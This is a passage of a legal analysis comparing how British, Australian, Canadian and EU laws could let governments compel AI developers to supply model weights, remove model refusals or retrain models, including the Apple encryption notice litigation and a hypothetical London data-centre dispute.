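Under the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the minister must first consult the company and consider how many users the notice would affect, whether compliance is feasible and what it would cost. The minister must then conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The notice can impose only the types of obligation already listed in regulations. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision, applying the principles of judicial review.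 If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the head of the oversight body, to approve the notice instead. The notice expires after two years unless the minister renews it.

The company and its staff must not reveal that a notice exists unless the minister permits it. The government can enforce both the notice and the secrecy requirement through the civil courts, and a company that defied an injunction would be in contempt. The government must pay at least part of the company's costs.

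A company that objects can send the notice back to the minister for review. During the review, it does not have to comply with the disputed parts, but since a 2024 amendment it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help investigators. A board of technical advisers reports on feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner reports on proportionality. The minister can then revoke the notice, or confirm or vary it with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval. Another 2024 change lets ministers require a company that has previously helped with warrants to tell them about certain planned changes to its services.

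The Act also provides for "national security notices", which are less well known but potentially more important for AI. They can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security, including providing services to help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". The same approval, secrecy and review rules apply. A minister cannot use a notice mainly to obtain something that requires a warrant.

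### Apple's encryption notice

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice about Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts iCloud files with keys stored only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the files even if a court orders it to. The Washington Post reported the notice in February, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users the same month.

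Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025, officially revealing that Apple was suing the home secretary over her power to issue such notices. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own case. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the powers "dangerous, disproportionate and intrusive".

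The first notice reportedly covered Americans' data as well as British users' data, and the US government objected. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice. But in September the Home Office issued a new one covering only British users, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

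The tribunal ruled on secrecy again on November 19, 2026. The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice, arguing that an answer would damage national security. The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and wrote that a full hearing was likely in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

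Part of the September hearing took place without Apple or the campaign groups, but a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in their interests. This was somewhat fairer than having a judge read the government's secret submissions with nobody to answer them. The process was still slow, taking 22 months to produce official confirmation that a notice existed, whereas US government pressure seems to have narrowed the demand within eight months. An AI developer with less support from its own government would probably have to wait for the tribunal.

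Apple avoided weakening its product by no longer offering the feature in Britain, while keeping it elsewhere. An AI developer could do the same with a private chat mode, though this would leave its British users less protected.

### Is a chatbot a telecommunications service?

The British government can give a notice to an AI developer only if the developer counts as a telecommunications operator. A developer that runs a chatbot for people in the United Kingdom probably does. The Act's definition covers services that help users create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and communications can include signals "between a person and a thing". A chatbot's user sends prompts over the internet to a machine, which stores them and writes replies. This broad wording favors the government, though the developer could argue that Parliament had telephone, email and messaging companies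 in mind, and that a chatbot is one end of a conversation, not the means of carrying it. A developer that only publishes model weights for others to download has a stronger argument that it isn't an operator, because it doesn't run a service.

A technical capability notice would matter most to a developer that cannot read its users' chats by design. The government could require the developer to maintain a way to read them, much as it did with Apple. For developers that already store readable chats, an ordinary demand for the data would usually be enough.

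The same notice is poorly suited to removing a model's refusals. Its purpose is to help carry out warrants and demands for communications data. Its provision on protective measures concerns electronic protection that the company has applied to "communications or data", and a model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, doesn't protect anyone's messages.

A national security notice could come much closer to compelling a developer to alter its model. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, might want a model to search for flaws in hostile states' software but find that the model's filters block many of the requests. The minister could argue that an unfiltered version would help GCHQ work more effectively, and might require the developer to retrain the model on the same reasoning. The developer would reply that forcing it to create a new product is disproportionate,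 especially if GCHQ could buy another model. A Judicial Commissioner would have to consider that objection, but the statute has no equivalent of the American rule that lets a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply.

The government can give a national security notice only to an operator in the United Kingdom, which limits the power in practice. If an American developer's London subsidiary only sells subscriptions, its staff may have no access to the weights or training systems. A developer with its main research team in London would be much more exposed to the power. There is no public record of a minister giving such a notice to an AI developer, but the secrecy rule would normally hide one.

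### Requests and notices in Australia

In 2018 Australia's Parliament added a similar system to the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (1997). It has one voluntary instrument and two compulsory ones. The Department of Home Affairs' annual report, *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (2026), shows how often police forces and similar agencies used these instruments.

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
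|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who issues it | The head of an intelligence, police or similar agency | The head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, or of a police or similar agency | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval |
| What it covers | Help, or preparations to give help later | Help the company can already give | Help the company may not yet be able to give |
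| Number in 2023–24 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Number in 2024–25 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

New South Wales Police made 43 of the 58 requests in 2024–25, and 23 requests concerned homicide and related offenses. The two compulsory notices in 2023–24 were the Australian Federal Police's first, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*. The small number of notices suggests that companies usually cooperate when asked, although they may be more willing to agree when they know a compulsory notice could follow. The figures also exclude requests and notices from the intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to want an unusual change to an AI model.

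Before issuing a capability notice, the attorney-general normally has to give the company at least 28 days to comment. The company can demand an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, who must consider whether the notice is proportionate, feasible and the least intrusive effective measure. The attorney-general has to consider their report but can go ahead against their advice. A notice lasts up to 12 months. The attorney-general can extend it only if the company agrees, but can issue a new notice on the same terms.

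Refusing to comply with a notice can bring a civil penalty of about A$10 million, as valued when Parliament passed the law. Revealing a notice without permission is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Companies may publish the total number of requests or notices they received over a period of at least six months. The government normally covers a company's reasonable costs, and anyone who complies is protected from civil lawsuits.

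This law covers AI developers because it applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and to companies that develop software for computers likely to connect to an Australian network. A developer that only publishes weights might therefore receive a notice, unlike in Britain. A notice may require, among other things, "modifying" the characteristics of a service or helping to develop or test a technology, which could include switching off a filter or retraining a model. The help must relate to safeguarding national security or to enforcing the law against offenses punishable by at least three years in prison.

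### Is removing a refusal a "systemic weakness"?

The Australian law's best-known protection is a ban on making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. The term means a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", but not one introduced only into technology connected with a particular person. A notice cannot require even a targeted weakness if it creates a material risk that an outsider could access someone else's secure information. A notice has no effect to the extent that it breaks these rules.

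The ban protects only "electronic protection", which under the Act includes authentication and encryption, so whether it protects a refusal depends on what the refusal does.

If a model refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent and its developer removes that refusal for every user in Australia, the ban on systemic weaknesses probably would not apply. The public would be in more danger, but nobody's password or encrypted file would be easier to open. The ban would be more useful for an AI assistant that can read its users' email and refuses to show it to anyone else. Training away that refusal for all users would let strangers obtain private information, so a court could reasonably treat the change as a systemic weakness.

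A model's refusals to help with hacking are harder to classify. The Act also forbids actions that would make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective". A developer could argue that giving the public an unrestricted hacking model would have this effect. The government could answer that the developer would be changing a tool that attackers use rather than building a weakness into the systems they attack.

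An agency could avoid most of these arguments by asking for a separate version for its own analysts. Other customers would keep the original model, so the change would not expose them to any weakness. The developer would then have to rely on the general requirements that the help be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible. It could also ask a court to review the decision.

### Court orders in Canada and the EU

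Under Canada's Criminal Code, a judge who issues a warrant can also order someone to give any help that may reasonably be considered necessary to carry it out. As in the United States, this ties the company's duty to a particular investigation. In June 2025 the Canadian government proposed a more general power in Bill C-2, which would have let the public safety minister order electronic service providers to build capabilities for investigators and to keep the orders secret. The bill defined these services broadly enough to include chatbots, but it would not have required companies to introduce a systemic vulnerability into electronic protections.

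The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state demand stored user data directly from a service provider in another. It does not cover model weights or require the provider to decrypt anything or build a new capability. A provider can object that another country's law forbids it to hand over the data, and a court then decides whether the order should stand. A company facing a British notice has no procedure designed for such conflicts.

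### Emergency regulations in Britain

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) gives ministers much greater power over property. The king, acting on ministers' advice, can make emergency regulations, as can a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, including taking property "with or without compensation". Three conditions must be met:

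- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- New rules are necessary to prevent, control or reduce its effects.
- The need for them is urgent.

An emergency can be a war or terrorist attack that threatens serious damage to national security, or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off energy, money or communications. The regulations must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency, and the minister must declare that they are compatible with human rights.

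If an AI-assisted cyberattack were shutting down power stations, a minister could make regulations requiring developers to give the defenders immediate access, without the usual filters, to models that are good at finding software flaws. If only one developer's model could help and that developer's service were down, the regulations might require the developer to supply the weights. An order to train a general-purpose military model would be much harder to justify, because the work could outlast the emergency and might have little to do with the attack.

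English law has not clearly settled whether a file of model weights is property. The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can, so a minister may be able to order the developer to copy the file even if it is not property. The classification would matter more if the developer asked for compensation.

The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them. Parliament can also amend or cancel them. A minister can make new regulations when the old ones expire, so the powers have no fixed end date, but each new set also needs Parliament's approval. Under the Act, expiry does not undo what officials did under the regulations, so the time limits do little for a developer that has already handed over its weights.

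Breaking the emergency regulations can be an offense punishable by up to three months in prison. Ministers cannot use the regulations to ban strikes or to require anyone, including a developer's researchers, to do military service. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes the powers as a last resort. Ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on other laws.

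### Control through an investment review

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies only when someone gains control or influence over a company or an asset, but it does not require an emergency. Assets include information with economic value, such as software, algorithms and trade secrets, so a license to use a model's weights could trigger a review, as could an investment in the developer. Buyers must notify the government before many deals involving AI companies, and the government can also examine deals that nobody reported.

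If the government finds a risk to national security, it can block or reverse the deal, or impose conditions that it reasonably considers necessary and proportionate. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It can also appoint someone to supervise or run a company's activities. The penalty for ignoring an order can be up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

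A minister could use this law to stop a foreign investor from moving a British developer's weights abroad, or to require that British staff control access to them. The law would be poorly suited to getting the government a copy of the weights, because conditions placed on a deal must address a risk the deal creates. If a developer already owns its model and isn't seeking investors, the government has no deal to review. That could change if the developer later needed money for its next model.

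### Canada's emergency powers in court

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 gives the government different powers in four kinds of emergency: public welfare, public order, international and war. In a public welfare emergency, such as a natural disaster, the government can requisition property and direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide. In an international emergency, it can also control a specified industry and appropriate property or services, which would cover an AI developer's data center and perhaps its model weights. The powers in a public order emergency are narrower and focus on matters such as assemblies, travel and essential services. The Act provides for reasonable compensation for losses.

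The government has invoked this Act only once, on February 14, 2022, when it declared a public order emergency in response to truckers and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Its orders required banks to freeze some protesters' accounts and let officials compel towing companies to remove vehicles. The emergency ended nine days later.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test, though its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, reached that view reluctantly. In January 2024, however, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable because there was no national emergency of the kind the Act requires, and existing laws could deal with most of the trouble. He also held that some of the measures violated protesters' rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal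 Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

These rulings make the Canadian Act a stronger restraint than US emergency laws, under which judges have rarely questioned whether an emergency was real. A Canadian minister who wanted a developer's model would have to show that ordinary purchasing and security laws were inadequate. But the first judgment came almost two years after the emergency ended. The banks could unfreeze the accounts, but a government that had taken a model could not reliably prove that it had deleted every copy.

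### Emergency cyber powers in Australia

Australia's emergency powers cover computers as well as property. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the government intervene when a serious cyberattack affects critical infrastructure, which can include important data centers. The home affairs minister can authorize directions to a company. If directions would not be effective, and the prime minister and defense minister agree, the home affairs minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate to take over the response.

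The Directorate may then enter the premises, change the computers and copy data from them, but only as far as necessary to respond to the attack. If hackers were stealing a model from a data center in Sydney, the Directorate could lawfully copy some of the files involved. It would need another legal basis to use the model afterwards.

### Priority requests in the EU

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026, resembles the priority system in the US Defense Production Act but is much weaker. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first declare an internal market emergency and list the goods and services that matter in the crisis. If there are serious shortages, the European Commission can then ask a company to prioritize certain orders.

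The company may refuse. If it accepts, it has to give the order priority, and the regulation protects it from liability to customers whose orders it delays. For example, the Commission could ask an AI developer for computing time during a pandemic if the Council had listed that service. The regulation gives the Commission no power to seize weights, remove safeguards or require retraining. The AI Act lets the Commission inspect weights for safety purposes, under a regulatory power with its own limits on use.

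Member states keep responsibility for national security, and their own laws can be much tougher than EU law. Under rules rewritten in 2023, the French government can requisition people, companies, goods and services in response to certain serious threats to the country. It compensates only direct, material and certain losses. A French AI developer would therefore have more reason to worry about a requisition decree than about an EU priority request.

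### Human rights limits on taking property

Britain and all EU member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects "possessions" in its first protocol. A government may take them only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this protection to intellectual property, and there is a good argument that it also covers valuable trade secrets such as model weights.

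Governments have considerable freedom in setting compensation for property they take. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that Britain had paid them far too little. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Britain, holding that compensation should normally be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a state may pay less than full market value when it nationalizes an industry. US takings law, by contrast, generally starts from market value.

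The court also said that the protocol's reference to international law protects only foreign owners. An American developer could therefore argue for better compensation than a British one, because international law has traditionally been stricter about taking foreigners' property.

If Britain only copied a model, it might argue that it had restricted the developer's control of its property without depriving the developer of that property. If a court agreed, compensation would be one factor in deciding whether the measure was fair, and the court would be less likely to require it. The developer would answer that the weights are valuable mostly because they are secret, so sharing them with a government takes away something important even if the developer keeps the original.

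These rights limit the power in the Civil Contingencies Act to take property "with or without compensation". Emergency regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down if they violate Convention rights. During a war or an emergency threatening the life of the nation, Britain could formally suspend some of its duties under the Convention, but only as far as the situation strictly required.

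Australia's Constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, while Canada's Charter of Rights does not protect property. A Canadian developer would therefore depend mainly on compensation under the Emergencies Act and other statutes.

### A minister in London wants an American model

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its best model in a London data center to serve European customers. A British company runs the building and the computers. The developer also has a London sales office, but only engineers in California can manage the weights. A British minister wants a copy for GCHQ, but the developer has refused to sell one.

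The data center company is the easiest target because it is in Britain and probably counts as a telecommunications operator, since it controls a system that carries communications. The minister could issue an equipment interference warrant, which lets an intelligence agency obtain information from a computer. A Judicial Commissioner would normally have to approve the warrant first, and the operator would then have to help. The warrant could be justified if GCHQ needed to examine the model because terrorists were using it. If GCHQ only wanted a useful tool, the minister would struggle to show that secretly copying a company's main product was necessary and proportionate.

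Even with a valid warrant, the data center company might supply only encrypted files. A capability notice can require a company to remove protection that it or someone acting on its behalf applied, but here the developer encrypted the weights for its own purposes and keeps the keys in California. GCHQ might try to copy the weights from the computers' memory while the model is running, but some hardware makes that difficult.

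The London sales office is also in Britain, but its staff cannot provide the key because they do not have it. The Act would allow the minister to send a technical capability notice to the parent company in California. But British courts can enforce such a notice against a company abroad only if it relates to interception or communications data. They could not enforce a notice to support equipment interference, the power most relevant to copying weights.

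In an emergency, regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act would give the minister a clearer basis for ordering the data center company to copy everything it holds, but they would not make the engineers in California cooperate. Neither would a national security notice, because it applies only to operators in the United Kingdom.

US export law could then forbid a handover that British law requires. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, but in June 2026 it placed controls on two of Anthropic's models. If similar controls covered the model in London, giving its weights or keys to GCHQ could require a US license even though the weights were already in Britain. Willful violations of US export law are punishable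 by up to 20 years in prison.

British secrecy rules might prevent the developer from asking Washington for permission. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president about its case but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. An AI developer under a similar notice might need a British minister's consent before applying for an American export license.

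Since 2022, a US–UK agreement has let each country's investigators send certain demands for users' data directly to companies in the other. The agreement covers communications and account information, but not a developer's own weights. The US statute behind it also bars such agreements from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data.

If the dispute reached an English court, the developer could not count on US law to excuse it. In a 2019 case involving an Iranian bank, the Court of Appeal held that judges can order a party to disclose documents even if foreign law forbids it, but should weigh the real risk of prosecution abroad against the need for the documents. The risk would be serious if US officials had specifically warned the developer not to hand over its model.

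The US government could also act before the British court did. It could press the developer to delete the London copy remotely, or use export rules to order the deletion. If a British order already required the developer or the data center company to preserve the file, deleting it could put them in contempt of court. Although Britain controls the building, the United States has power over the people who hold the keys and will train the next version. Even if GCHQ obtained the file, the developer might refuse to update it.

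A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its most valuable weights in the United States and serving British users over the internet. That might slow the service, and some European customers want their data processed closer to home. Keeping the weights there would also leave them more exposed to the US government.
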